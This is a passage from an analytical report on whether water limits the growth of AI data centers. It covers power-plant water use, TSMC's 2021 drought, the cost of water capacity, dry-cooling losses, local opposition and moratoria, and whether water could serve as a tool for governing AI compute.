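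In Texas the correction probably goes the other way. Wind and solar supply 30% of the state's electricity and lower average water consumption to about 0.8 L/kWh, but they can't produce more on demand. A gas plant that raises its output to supply a data center consumes about 0.9 L/kWh, and a coal plant consumes 1.9 L/kWh. Mader argues that the AI boom is also keeping old coal plants open. Where that is true, data centers are responsible for more water consumption than an estimate based on the average would show.

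Gaster also objects that the national estimate ignores on-site generation and technology companies' contracts to buy renewable power. Leaving out on-site generation is a real and growing gap. The effect of the contracts is harder to judge, because a contract saves water only if it leads to a wind or solar farm that no one would have built otherwise.

Most of this water is unsuitable for drinking, so Han and colleagues leave it out of their study of public water systems. In Texas, some gas plants on the Gulf Coast withdraw huge volumes of seawater, which raises COMPASS's average withdrawal for grid electricity to 87 gallons (329 liters) per kilowatt-hour. That average is therefore useless for judging pressure on fresh water. But a power plant can still harm a river or aquifer by taking untreated water from it.

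### Two kinds of water use in two places

A study by Guidi and Dominici at Harvard separates the water data centers use for cooling from the water used to generate their electricity. It estimated that 472 large US data centers use a total of about 300 billion liters (79 billion gallons) a year, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). About three quarters of that is for electricity. The institute calls the total "operational water use", which must mean water consumed rather than withdrawn, because power plants' withdrawals would be far larger.

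That leaves roughly 75 billion liters (20 billion gallons) for cooling, close to the Berkeley figure. The 225 billion liters (59 billion gallons) for electricity is little more than a quarter of Berkeley's estimate. The studies don't cover the same data centers, so the treatment of hydropower may not explain all of the difference in the electricity estimates.

Guidi and Dominici find that cooling puts pressure on local water supplies, especially in dry basins in the West and the south-central states, while the water used to generate electricity comes from a wider region. Adding the two together isn't much use to a water utility, which can build a treatment plant for cooling water but has no control over the water used for electricity.

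Other forecasts are harder to use because it isn't clear what they count. Ceres, a sustainability nonprofit, estimates that indirect water use could rise by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons (16 to 29 trillion liters) by 2030, according to Facilities Dive. Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 457 billion kilowatt-hours more in 2030 than in 2024. Dividing the extra water by the extra electricity gives 34 to 63 liters per kilowatt-hour, many times more than power plants consume, so Ceres is almost certainly counting withdrawals rather than consumption. More worryingly, Ceres found that in seven states with around half of the country's data centers, 66% of electricity generation relies on water from areas with medium-high or worse water stress.

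### Will power plants run short of water first?

Gaster calls indirect consumption "the real elephant in the pool", which might suggest that power plants will run short of water before data centers do. Water has constrained power plants before. During a drought in 2007, Duke Energy cut generation at two coal stations in North Carolina because the water they returned to the river was too warm for their permits. In the Texas Panhandle, the Tolk coal plant depends on groundwater from the shrinking Ogallala Aquifer. In 2023 its owner, Xcel, decided to close it four years early.

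Neither plant was built for data centers, though, and there seems to be no clear recent case of a water shortage stopping or delaying a plant that was. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, since a developer who can't get water may quietly choose another site. Ceres told Latitude Media that hardly any data center developers or power companies report their water risks.

The water needed to generate electricity will probably limit few data centers. A data center needs water at its own site, but its electricity can come from a plant hundreds of miles away. Developers can choose wind, solar or simple-cycle turbines, or put dry cooling on a steam plant. None of these options requires a new reservoir, though they may cost more or supply less power when it is needed most.

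Texas also has water set aside for power plants. Its coal plants have rights to consume 116 billion gallons (439 billion liters) a year, by Mader's count, and in 2024 they consumed 34 billion (129 billion liters). The unused 82 billion gallons (310 billion liters) would be enough for about 40 GW of gas plants running all year at the state's average rate. Some of that water isn't available in a drought, but older rights have priority in Texas. Several owners already plan to convert coal plants to gas, which uses about half as much water per kilowatt-hour.

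The state's water plan also leaves room for power plants to use more water. It assumes that steam power plants will need 304 billion gallons (1.15 trillion liters) a year, and the Texas Water Development Board's *Steam-Electric Water Demand Projections Methodology* holds projected demand constant through 2080. If ERCOT's original forecast of 77,965 MW came true and gas plants supplied all of it, they would consume about 160 billion gallons (600 billion liters) a year. With the 116 billion gallons that thermal plants consumed in 2024, the total would be about 276 billion, which is still within the plan. Under ERCOT's revised forecast, the new plants would add only about 45 billion gallons (170 billion liters).

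Enough water statewide doesn't guarantee enough for every power plant, because individual rivers can still run dry. The risk is greatest in a hot drought, when rivers are low and warm, air conditioners raise demand for electricity, and dry-cooled plants produce less. A shortage then would more likely reduce power for a few days or weeks than stop it permanently. In most places, limited water capacity at the data center's own site is likely to become a problem sooner, and dry cooling there can usually solve it.

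### What water does in a chip factory

Chip factories use water mainly for rinsing. Machines coat, etch and polish a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps, and after many of them the factory washes off chemicals and particles with ultrapure water. Tap water contains enough minerals to ruin a chip, so the factory filters almost everything out of it first. The factory also uses water to clean exhaust gases and supply its cooling towers.

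*Data Centers and Water Use*, a fact sheet by the Data Center Coalition, a lobby group, cites a Bluefield Research estimate that the semiconductor industry uses 59 billion gallons (223 billion liters) of water a year, compared with 39 billion (148 billion liters) for data centers in 2025. The fact sheet doesn't separate withdrawal from consumption. The semiconductor figure also includes chips for cars, phones and other products, so the comparison is of little use for judging AI's water use.

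A rough comparison of the water needed to make one GPU and to power it is more useful. Making a 30 cm wafer is commonly estimated to take 2,200 gallons (8,300 liters) of water. A wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips, and Nvidia's recent GPUs use two each, so each GPU takes about 280 liters (73 gallons). Advanced chips need more steps than average, some chips are defective, and memory and packaging also need water. If the real figure is therefore five times as high, each GPU takes 1,400 liters (370 gallons). In the racks described earlier, each GPU accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts. Texas gas plants would evaporate 1,400 liters in about a month and a half of supplying that power.

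Making a GPU probably takes far less water than powering it over its working life. This comparison overstates chipmaking's water use, because the wafer figure counts all the water a factory takes in, much of which it later discharges. Chipmaking still matters because so much of it happens in Taiwan.

### TSMC and the drought of 2021

Taiwan relies on typhoons to fill its reservoirs, and in 2020, for the first time in 56 years, none made landfall. By the following spring, a main reservoir for Hsinchu, where TSMC has its headquarters, was less than 10% full. In Taichung, where TSMC made the generation of chips that included Nvidia's A100, households had no tap water two days a week. The government told factories in the area's science parks to cut water use by 15%.

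TSMC's plants in Taiwan's science parks withdrew an average of about 41 million gallons (156 million liters) of water a day in 2019. The company already reused more than four fifths of its process water, so it had few easy ways left to save water. It brought in water by tanker truck. Replacing 15% of its normal supply would have taken nearly 1,200 loads a day at 20 metric tons each, which is possible for a while but very awkward. Replacing all of it would have taken 7,800 loads a day.

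The government helped more than the trucks could by stopping irrigation on about 74,000 hectares (183,000 acres) of farmland, roughly a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated land. It compensated the farmers. A new pipeline also carried water to Hsinchu from neighboring Taoyuan. Heavy rain arrived around the beginning of June.

TSMC said the drought did not affect production. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2021 was 28% higher than a year earlier, which rules out a serious interruption, though not small losses, since revenue also depends on prices. No chipmaker is publicly known to have cut its output of AI chips for lack of water, in that drought or since.

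In 2022, a plant in Tainan began supplying TSMC with reclaimed industrial wastewater, a source that depends less on rain. The company aims to get more than 60% of its water from reclaimed sources by 2030. But it has also built more factories, which need more water. In a longer drought, it would again need the government to put chip factories ahead of farms.

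## Is water a limit on the growth of AI compute?

In most of the cases so far, water changed how companies built and cooled data centers without stopping them. The constraint differed from place to place. Taiwan was short of water at the source because a drought had nearly emptied a main reservoir. Lebanon and Johor had water within reach but too little capacity to treat it and deliver it where it was needed. Tucson and the Imperial Valley had enough water, but the developers lacked consent or a legal right to use it.

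| Case | What was scarce | What the developer did | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant | Nothing, with the design it chose. Cooling towers could have exceeded the legal limit on lake water, 7 MGD (26 million liters per day) of withdrawal | Used dry cooling for more than 90% of servers | Some extra electricity |
| Meta, Lebanon | Daily capacity | Reserved 8 MGD (30 million liters per day) of peak-day withdrawal and is waiting for the pipes | Over $120 million for water and other public works, and perhaps up to 8% of its computing from 2028 to 2030 |
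| Beale, Tucson | Consent | Switched to dry cooling and used private wells | Probably a tenant, perhaps a tenth of its computing on hot days and up to a year |
| Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing | Legal right and consent | Sued | The whole 330 MW so far |
| Data center operators, Johor | Daily capacity in the south of the state | Turned to reclaimed water, tankers and other sources | No known cancellations, though openings slowed |
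| Power plant owners, Texas | No clear shortage for data centers | Nothing unusual | No known loss |
| TSMC, Taiwan | Source, during a drought | Brought in water by truck while the government idled farms | No known loss of AI chips |

The developers in Mount Pleasant, Lebanon, Tucson and Johor could get electricity and permission to build, and all of them are operating or building. Besides its water problem, the Imperial Valley company has no promise of electricity and no valid approval.

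These cases left public records because someone sued, voted or asked for documents, so they are not a random sample. A developer who asked a utility for water, was refused and bought land elsewhere would not be in the table.

Whether such shortages limit AI depends on how much they stop:

- One site. The data center proposed in Newton County, Georgia, asked for more water than the county could supply. A company that loses a site can look for another.
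- One cooling design. Tucson's refusal ruled out evaporative cooling at Project Blue, but Beale is still building the data center.
- A region. A shortage of water could hold back a whole region if electricity is also short there, because dry cooling needs more of it. Johor restricted water across an entire state, but it had spare power and plenty of wastewater.
- Total compute. Water would limit the total only if developers could neither move nor change their cooling, or if doing so cost them a lot of computing, money or time.

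Water clearly limits the choice of sites and cooling designs. Estimating the cost of supplying it and the cost of doing without it helps in judging its effect on total compute.

### The cost of supplying the water

Han and colleagues estimate how much new water capacity US data centers would need between 2024 and 2030. Their baseline calculation has five steps.

1. The electricity used for computing grows by 21 to 23% a year in the low-growth case and by 29 to 32% in the high-growth case.
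2. On-site water consumption per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level. Average-day withdrawal then rises from 68–79 MGD (257–299 million liters per day) in 2024 to 223–402 MGD (0.84–1.5 billion liters per day) in 2030.
3. A peaking factor of 4.5 converts average-day withdrawal into the capacity that utilities would have to set aside for the peak day.
4. Subtracting the capacity needed in 2024 leaves the new capacity.
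5. Each MGD of capacity costs $10 million to $40 million, a range based on 17 water projects, six of them related to data centers.

They repeat the calculation with water use per kilowatt-hour falling by 5% or 10% a year.

| Water use per kWh | New capacity, low growth | New capacity, high growth | Value, low growth | Value, high growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2024 level | 697 MGD (2.6 billion liters per day) | 1,451 MGD (5.5 billion liters per day) | $7–28 billion | $15–58 billion |
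| Falls 5% a year | 431 MGD (1.6 billion liters per day) | 972 MGD (3.7 billion liters per day) | $4–17 billion | $10–39 billion |
| Falls 10% a year | 227 MGD (0.86 billion liters per day) | 604 MGD (2.3 billion liters per day) | $2–9 billion | $6–24 billion |

Han and colleagues put the value generally on the order of $10 billion, and up to $58 billion. For scale, New York City supplies an average of about 1 billion gallons (3.8 billion liters) of water per day.

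The baseline volumes look high. Judging by its water figures, the estimate covers about 32 GW of new computing in the low-growth case and 66 GW in the high-growth case. If all of it used cooling towers at the rate in the earlier 100 MW example, it would withdraw about 400 to 820 MGD (1.5 to 3.1 billion liters per day). The baseline is about 75% higher than that, even though many new data centers will use dry cooling. Heat from chillers explains some of the gap. The rest must be mostly safety margin, which operators request and utilities have to reserve. The baseline is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much water developers might request than as a forecast of how much they will use.

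The estimate with a 10% yearly improvement may be too low for a different reason. It keeps the peaking factor at 4.5 while annual water use falls. Hybrid cooling cuts annual use without lowering the peak, so the factor rises. The need for capacity falls as much as estimated only if new designs also use less water on the hottest day, as Microsoft's design in Wisconsin does.

Even the highest figure, $58 billion, is small beside the industry's spending. Epoch AI expects investment in AI data centers to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. It puts the cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus at $32 billion, including the computers, so $58 billion would not pay for two. If the 1.2 GW campus used cooling towers, it would need about 15 MGD (57 million liters per day) of withdrawal capacity. At the prices Han and colleagues use, that capacity would cost $150 million to $600 million,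 or 0.5 to 1.9% of the cost of the campus.

Towns can't spend as much as developers. Han and colleagues cite estimates that US water and wastewater systems already need $1.3 trillion to $3.4 trillion of investment over 20 years. The developer can usually afford to pay for the town's new capacity, but paying doesn't remove the delay. Epoch AI puts the construction time for the Abilene campus at about two years, whereas Lebanon will get its full supply almost nine years after the state first approached the Indianapolis utility.

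### Is there enough water for 100 GW?

US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030 if current growth continues, according to another Epoch AI guide, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The earlier example gave on-site consumption of 0.94 MGD for 100 MW. If all 100 GW became heat and every data center removed all its heat by evaporation, all year, on-site consumption would be a thousand times as high, at 0.94 billion gallons (3.6 billion liters) a day.

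Epoch AI estimates that US agriculture uses 100 billion gallons (379 billion liters) of water a day, so the data centers would consume a little under 1% as much. The agricultural figure is probably for withdrawal rather than consumption, since it is close to the irrigation withdrawals implied by the national data in Han and colleagues. Data centers would withdraw 1.25 billion gallons (4.7 billion liters) a day, or slightly over 1% of the agricultural figure.

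The same data centers' water use is much larger relative to what customers of public water systems consume. Those customers consume about 4.2 billion gallons (16 billion liters) a day in total, by the figures Han and colleagues use, and evaporating enough water to remove 100 GW of heat would add 22% to that. The country has enough water for 100 GW of AI, but most of it goes to farms, and there is usually no pipe or legal arrangement to bring it to a data center.

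### The cost of doing without

If a data center can't get more electricity, dry cooling leaves less of it for computing. In the earlier comparison of two Google data centers, annual PUE differed by 6.4 to 10.2%. The whole industry would also have less electricity for computing if its annual supply were fixed and it switched from heavy evaporation to dry cooling.

computing electricity = total electricity / PUE

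The switch would reduce computing by:

- 1 − 1/1.064 = 6.0% with the smaller increase in PUE
- 1 − 1/1.102 = 9.3% with the larger increase

Ostrovsky reports that the power requirements of AI data centers have roughly doubled every year. If computing capacity doubles yearly too, growth makes up for the loss in:

- 12 × log₂(1.064) = 1.1 months
- 12 × log₂(1.102) = 1.7 months

The industry would reach each level of computing one to two months later than it otherwise would. This delay would not build up from year to year, but it would be longer if growth were slower. At 30% growth a year, close to the high-growth case in Han and colleagues, the delay would be 2.8 to 4.4 months.

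The real loss is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that every data center now relies heavily on evaporation. Many already use little water, and chips that accept warmer coolant reduce the need for chillers. But the PUE figures come from one company's sites, and a data center that is less efficient or in a hotter climate could lose more.

### Why a limit on peak power costs more

The calculation above holds annual electricity use constant, but a data center's grid connection usually limits the power it can draw at any moment. Dry cooling needs the most power on the hottest afternoons, so an operator that wants to run every computer at all times has to reserve enough power for cooling then.

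A dry-cooled site with a limit of 100 MW can run 74 MW of computers at the hot-day PUEs assumed earlier for Tucson, 11% less than with evaporation. On a mild day, when its PUE might be 1.15, the site would draw about 85 MW in total and leave the other 15 MW unused. A few hot afternoons would therefore reduce the amount of computing the operator could run all year.

If AI computing capacity doubles every year, losing 11% of it amounts to a delay of two months. Han and colleagues write that evaporative cooling can reduce peak power demand by 10 to 35%. The upper part of that range almost certainly refers to the power used for cooling, as the comparison with Amazon's plans in Louisiana showed, so a loss of around a tenth is more realistic. If evaporation did save 35% of a site's total power, dry cooling under a fixed power limit would cut computing by 35% and set the industry back more than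 seven months.

Operators can avoid most of this loss by installing the extra computers and slowing them down in hot weather. If the site had to cut computing by 11% for 10% of the year, it would lose only about 1% of its annual total. Such cuts seem technically possible. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which Oracle, Nvidia and others reduced a data center's power use by 25% for three hours by delaying less urgent work. Training an AI model is easier to delay for a few hours than answering users' questions.

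Grid operators also want this flexibility. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could free 76 GW of capacity if data centers cut their annual energy use by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peak times. Grid demand often peaks in the hot weather that makes dry cooling expensive, so one agreement to slow down could ease both problems. Ostrovsky adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

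### Will water become a bigger constraint than power?

Han and colleagues argue that water is becoming a serious bottleneck that the industry underestimates. The US has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and separate, while its roughly 3,000 power utilities share regional grids. A developer short of electricity can build a gas plant on site, but few data centers have their own source of cooling water. Han and colleagues add that water shortages are easy to miss because a data center that uses dry cooling for lack of water looks like one that doesn't need water.

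Han and colleagues support this with a forecast from Energy and Environmental Economics (E3), the consultancy that published the paper by Bessasparis and colleagues. By their account, E3 projects that within five years water will matter more than access to power in choosing data center sites.

E3's own wording is weaker. Bessasparis and colleagues expect power to influence siting less over the next several years as supply catches up with demand, and water availability and community opposition to "carry greater importance", but they do not write that water will overtake power. A chart in the paper compares siting factors over time, but it is labeled "Illustrative" in its title, and the paper doesn't explain how they set the weights. E3 works for utilities, regulators, developers and investors in the power sector, and the paper names no sponsor. E3 has no obvious reason to exaggerate the importance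 of water, but its forecast should carry only the weight of an expert opinion in a paper about electricity demand.

The reasoning behind the forecast also has a gap. If electricity becomes easier to get, dry cooling becomes easier too, which should make water less important to developers. Water might still matter more relative to power because power would matter less, but that would not mean water was limiting computing more than it does now.

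Epoch AI takes the opposite view and calls power "the most important thing to know about an AI data center". It says other factors usually matter much less than power to where companies build. In its guide, Epoch estimates that US AI data centers will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, about 5% of the country's average generation at the upper end. That is manageable in the United States or China but would take half of France's generation. Ostrovsky says grid connections are the bottleneck and argues that companies that can pay for chips can probably pay for power, because energy costs little by comparison.

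The same argument applies to water, which costs even less, but developers can't always get water quickly by paying more. xAI used gas turbines to open a 140 MW data center in 122 days, and nobody can build a reservoir or 52 miles of water mains that fast. Epoch AI still has the better argument about total compute, because a data center can use dry cooling instead of water and be only slightly less efficient, but it can't run without electricity.

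Gaster, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that is enthusiastic about AI, thinks the water problem can be solved. He argues that cooling with almost no water already exists and is only "a bit more expensive", and that the United States has local shortages but no national one. He thinks the country lacks good state regulation based on the condition of each watershed. The calculations above mostly support him on cost. He is less convincing on hot climates, because his argument there relies heavily on new chips that accept warmer coolant. Older chips and conventional servers will be in use for years, and they will need either chillers or evaporation.

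Andy Masley, a blogger, goes further and calls AI's water use a "fake problem" because it is small compared with other uses. By his figures, US data centers consumed about 50 million gallons (189 million liters) a day on site in 2023, or 0.04% of the freshwater the country consumes. He expects about 150 million gallons (568 million liters) a day by 2030, as much as 260 square miles (670 square kilometers) of irrigated corn uses. He adds that data centers in the Phoenix area bring in 50 times as much tax revenue per gallon of water as golf courses.

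Han and colleagues roughly agree with Masley about the volumes. Their baseline for on-site consumption in 2030 is 60 to 110 billion gallons a year, or 164 to 301 million gallons (0.62 to 1.1 billion liters) a day. If water efficiency improves by 10% a year, that falls by about half, and the top of the range is close to Masley's 150 million gallons a day. They disagree mainly about what to compare the volume with. Masley's figure is about 0.1% of all the freshwater that the United States consumes, but 3.6% of what customers of public water systems consume.

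Comparisons with golf have the same weakness. Masley calculates that data centers in 2030 will consume 8% as much water on site as US golf courses do now. But Han and colleagues note that drinking water makes up about 10% or less of the water golf courses use, whereas data centers use mostly drinking water. Counting drinking water alone, data centers would use around 80% as much as golf courses, or more.

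National averages also leave out the day of peak demand, which is what a small utility has to worry about. Masley accepts that data centers can strain local systems and need careful planning, and he names Newton County as a place where one contributed to higher water costs. He argues that in dry places, data centers should compete with other businesses for water and outbid the less valuable ones. That would probably work if water were for sale, but often it isn't. The company in the Imperial Valley got no water, even though it could afford the price it calculated it might have to pay, which was 55 times what farmers pay per gallon.

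The disagreement is therefore partly about whether water is a problem for towns or for companies. For a town with 1 MGD (3.8 million liters per day) to spare, Han and colleagues are right that a single data center's request for water can use up that capacity. For a company deciding how much computing to build over the next five years, Epoch AI is right that electricity matters more. S&P Global, which rates companies' debt, takes a position close to Epoch AI's. It does not consider water stress a material credit risk for data centers today, but it warns that local opposition could increase the risk and eventually lead to operators losing their permission to build.

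### Blocked and delayed projects

Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly in the United States, and water is among the most common complaints. Two sets of counts appear most often in the news. Data Center Watch, which sells research on the political risks of data center projects, counts those that local opposition has blocked or delayed:

- January to March 2026: at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That roughly matched the whole of 2025.
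- April to June 2026: 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports $64 billion of halted investment for July to September. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier ones, because a "halted" project is not necessarily the same as one that opponents delayed.

At least 25 data center projects were canceled in 2025, and nearly 100 faced some opposition, according to *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* by Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reports that the canceled projects would have used 4.7 GW and that there were four times as many cancellations as in 2024. Gizmodo reports that about 40% of the data centers that face sustained opposition are eventually canceled.

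The totals depend heavily on what people count. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents have blocked or stalled projects worth more than $170 billion since January 2024, although Data Center Watch's figures for the first half of 2026 alone add up to $198 billion. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database in February 2026. Sightline found that delays were far more common, affecting over a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025.

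Heatmap's review found that water was the most common reason for opposition, raised in more than 40% of contested projects. Carbon Direct found that the main argument was about secrecy, including non-disclosure agreements and hidden tenants. These findings can both be true, because residents who object to a data center usually give several reasons. In Tucson, residents complained about water, electricity bills and secrecy, and no one can say how the council would have voted if water had not been an issue.

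A project may end for a reason other than the one its opponents give. Gaster calls water "a convenient hook" for wider opposition to data centers and AI, because it gives opponents access to regulatory procedures. Bluefield Research, a consultancy, describes access to water as leverage that communities use to set terms for developers. A community can do this even when it has plenty of water.

Many proposed data centers would never have opened anyway. Bessasparis and colleagues describe developers who ask for several grid connections to get one quickly, so a "blocked" project may be a duplicate of one that goes ahead elsewhere. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from 30 GW to 13 GW after Ohio began making data centers pay for most of the electricity they request, whether or not they use it. That 17 GW drop is more than three times the capacity of all the projects that Heatmap counted as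 canceled in 2025.

The counts can also miss projects that developers dropped for lack of water before announcing them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that some states and towns are now restricting data centers before anyone has proposed one. Better records would help, but Next 10, a research group, found no public information about the cooling system or the type of water used for most data centers in California.

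As a rough estimate, if water was the real cause of 40% of the cancellations in 2025, which is probably too high, water disputes would account for about 1.9 GW of canceled capacity. That is 6 to 9% of the power that Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need by late 2027. If capacity doubles every year, growth would make up for the loss in one to two months. Cancellations rose in 2026, so the figure for that year will be higher.

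Some of that capacity also moves to other places. "Developers facing organized resistance don't stop building: They relocate," Professor Aldrich says in Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*. The industry's overall growth fits this. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that investment kept rising despite the opposition. *CBRE* (Vincent, 2026), an article on figures from the property firm CBRE, reports record construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of capacity vacant in the main US markets.

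Moving takes time, though, and delays are widespread. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate by Sightline that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 might open late. Sightline attributes this to power shortages, permitting and local opposition, but does not estimate how much of the delay water causes.

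## Could water be used to govern AI compute?

Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power. Water would be a weak tool for a government that wanted to do this. Water disputes already delay some data centers and move others, and a water authority can influence where a company builds and how it cools the building. The authority may also learn about a project early, but it has little control over how much computing the industry ends up with.

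### The four properties

The best-known case for compute governance comes from Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare computing power with the other things AI developers need, such as data, algorithms and skilled people, and argue that four properties make it easier to govern:

- Detectability. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large building with a lot of power and cooling.
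- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm, because anyone can copy it.
- Quantifiability. An inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.
- Supply chain concentration. A single company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few firms dominate other steps, such as chip design and the machines that print the circuits.

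Governments have already acted on these properties. US export rules introduced in October 2022 barred companies from selling Chinese organizations the chips most relevant to AI. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, made companies report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

Sastry and colleagues also describe the limits. Someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial building, and developers might learn to spread training across many smaller sites. Finding a data center also doesn't reveal which AI models it runs.

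Water does worse than chips on all four properties, and worse than electricity on most of them.

| Property | AI chips | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, in large clusters | Yes. Substations and power lines are visible | Only if the site evaporates a lot of it |
| Excludable | Yes. A data center can't compute without chips | Mostly. A site can't run without power, but it can build its own plant | Weakly. A site can use dry cooling, wells or reclaimed water |
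| Quantifiable | Yes. Number of chips times performance | Fairly well. Total use is 1.08 to 1.46 times computing use at the 12 operators in the earlier table | Poorly. Water per kilowatt-hour varies more than twentyfold among the same operators |
| Concentrated supply | One main manufacturer | About 3,000 US utilities on shared grids | About 50,000 US community water systems |

Water use is a poor measure of computing. Suppose a regulator knows only that a data center consumes 1 MGD (3.8 million liters per day) on site, averaged over a year. This implies 116 MW of computing at the highest company WUE in the earlier table, 1.36 L/kWh, but about 2,600 MW at the lowest, 0.06 L/kWh. If the regulator knew instead that the site used 100 MW of electricity, the range implied by the same table would be much narrower, from 68 to 93 MW of computing.

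Legal control of water is also scattered. Federal law does little to regulate water consumption, as Gaster explains, and each state makes its own rules. Western states generally give priority to whoever claimed the water first, while eastern states let landowners beside a river make "reasonable" use of it. To ration AI through water, the federal government would have to override these systems or persuade the states to cooperate, whereas it can restrict chip exports with a single rule.

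### Refusing water to a 1 GW site

Suppose a company plans an AI campus with a 1 GW electricity supply and cooling towers. At the rate in the earlier 100 MW example, the campus would withdraw 12.5 MGD (47 million liters per day) and consume 9.4 MGD (36 million liters per day) on site. Suppose also that a regulator who wants less AI computing refuses to allow evaporative cooling. The company has three main options.

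1. **Dry cooling.** By the earlier estimates for a site with a fixed power limit, the campus would lose about 11% of its computing, or only about 1% over the year if the company slowed its computers down in hot weather. It could also avoid the loss by finding another 125 MW of electricity.
2. **Reclaimed water.** If the regulator refuses only drinking water, the company can still use cooling towers. With reverse osmosis, it would need about 12.5 MGD of treated sewage, roughly the amount that 90,000 American homes produce. The plant that xAI promised Memphis is about this size, and the utility's estimate of $200 million for it is less than 1% of the cost of a 1 GW campus. The company would lose no computing capacity, but it might have to wait a year or more for the plant.
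3. **Another jurisdiction.** The company builds the campus somewhere else. The regulator has kept 1 GW out of its own territory, but the national total falls only for as long as the move delays the campus. Against the 20 to 30 GW that Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need by late 2027, a missing gigawatt sets the total back by less than a month if capacity doubles every year.

The company therefore loses 1 to 11% of one site's computing, or some time, because of the refusal. To have a larger effect, the regulator would have to block the alternatives. Also refusing reclaimed water and wells would not affect a dry-cooled campus. Refusing every connection, including those for toilets and fire hydrants, would amount to a ban on building, which a zoning authority can impose more directly. Tucson refused all city water to Project Blue, but the developer got permits for private wells. Even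 if every state banned evaporative cooling, the earlier estimates suggest that US computing would fall behind by only about two months.

Refusing water would also be a poorly targeted way to govern AI compute. A ban on evaporative cooling would probably cost a company that stores hospital records more per megawatt than one that trains frontier models, because conventional air-cooled servers depend more on chillers than new liquid-cooled AI halls do.

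A regulator could instead supply the water on conditions. The company should accept any condition that costs it less than going without evaporation. At the price of OpenAI's campus in Abilene ($32 billion for 1.2 GW), a 1 GW campus costs about $27 billion, so 1 to 11% of its computing is worth very roughly $0.3 to 3 billion. This gives a town real bargaining power over pipes, sewers and the publication of water data. Amazon and Meta have already agreed to pay for public works in Louisiana and Indiana. But a company that expects to earn far more from its next model would buy dry coolers rather than give up the model.

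### Moratoria

A moratorium on data centers temporarily stops approvals or construction. It usually applies regardless of cooling design, so a developer can't avoid it by switching to dry cooling. Water is often one reason for a moratorium, but the government enforces the moratorium through building or environmental permits.

Most restrictions so far are local. By August 2026, more than 100 US local governments had banned or restricted data centers, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). St. Charles, Missouri, was among the first cities to adopt a one-year ban, in August 2025. Fulton County, Indiana, did the same in March 2026, and DeKalb County, Georgia, put off new projects until June 2026, according to *From National Conference of State Legislatures* (2026), an article reposted on a personal blog. Local freezes can be legally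 fragile, as Imperial County's first one was.

States have proposed many moratoria on data centers but adopted few. The North Dakota Legislature (2026) cites a count of 15 states with moratorium bills in the 2025–26 sessions. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project already under way at a former paper mill, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

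New York became the first state with a statewide moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the state's environmental agency must hold certain permit applications for data centers of 50 MW or more until another agency finishes a study of the industry's effects. Applications that the agency had already declared complete can go ahead, as can facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The order doesn't affect permits from local governments. Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

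The order's stated aims do not include AI safety. The study will cover energy, water use and quality, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul said that progress should not bring "a higher utility bill, deleted water supply, or noise pollution" (King 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). When the study is complete, the agency can start issuing permits again whether or not AI models have become safer.

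New York's legislature had passed a broader bill in June. It would put a one-year pause on state permits for data centers above 20 MW and add rules on renewable energy, labor and public hearings. The bill was still waiting for Hochul's decision in early September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

Texas has used electricity rather than water to restrict data centers. According to McGuireWoods, it halted new grid connections for them pending an audit by ERCOT, its main grid operator. A halt like this is harder to design around than a refusal of water, although some developers can build their own gas plants.

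### The national proposal

One bill in Congress does give AI safety as a reason. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026, as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with warnings from AI executives and researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". It would then stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet three sets of conditions:

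- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they don't threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
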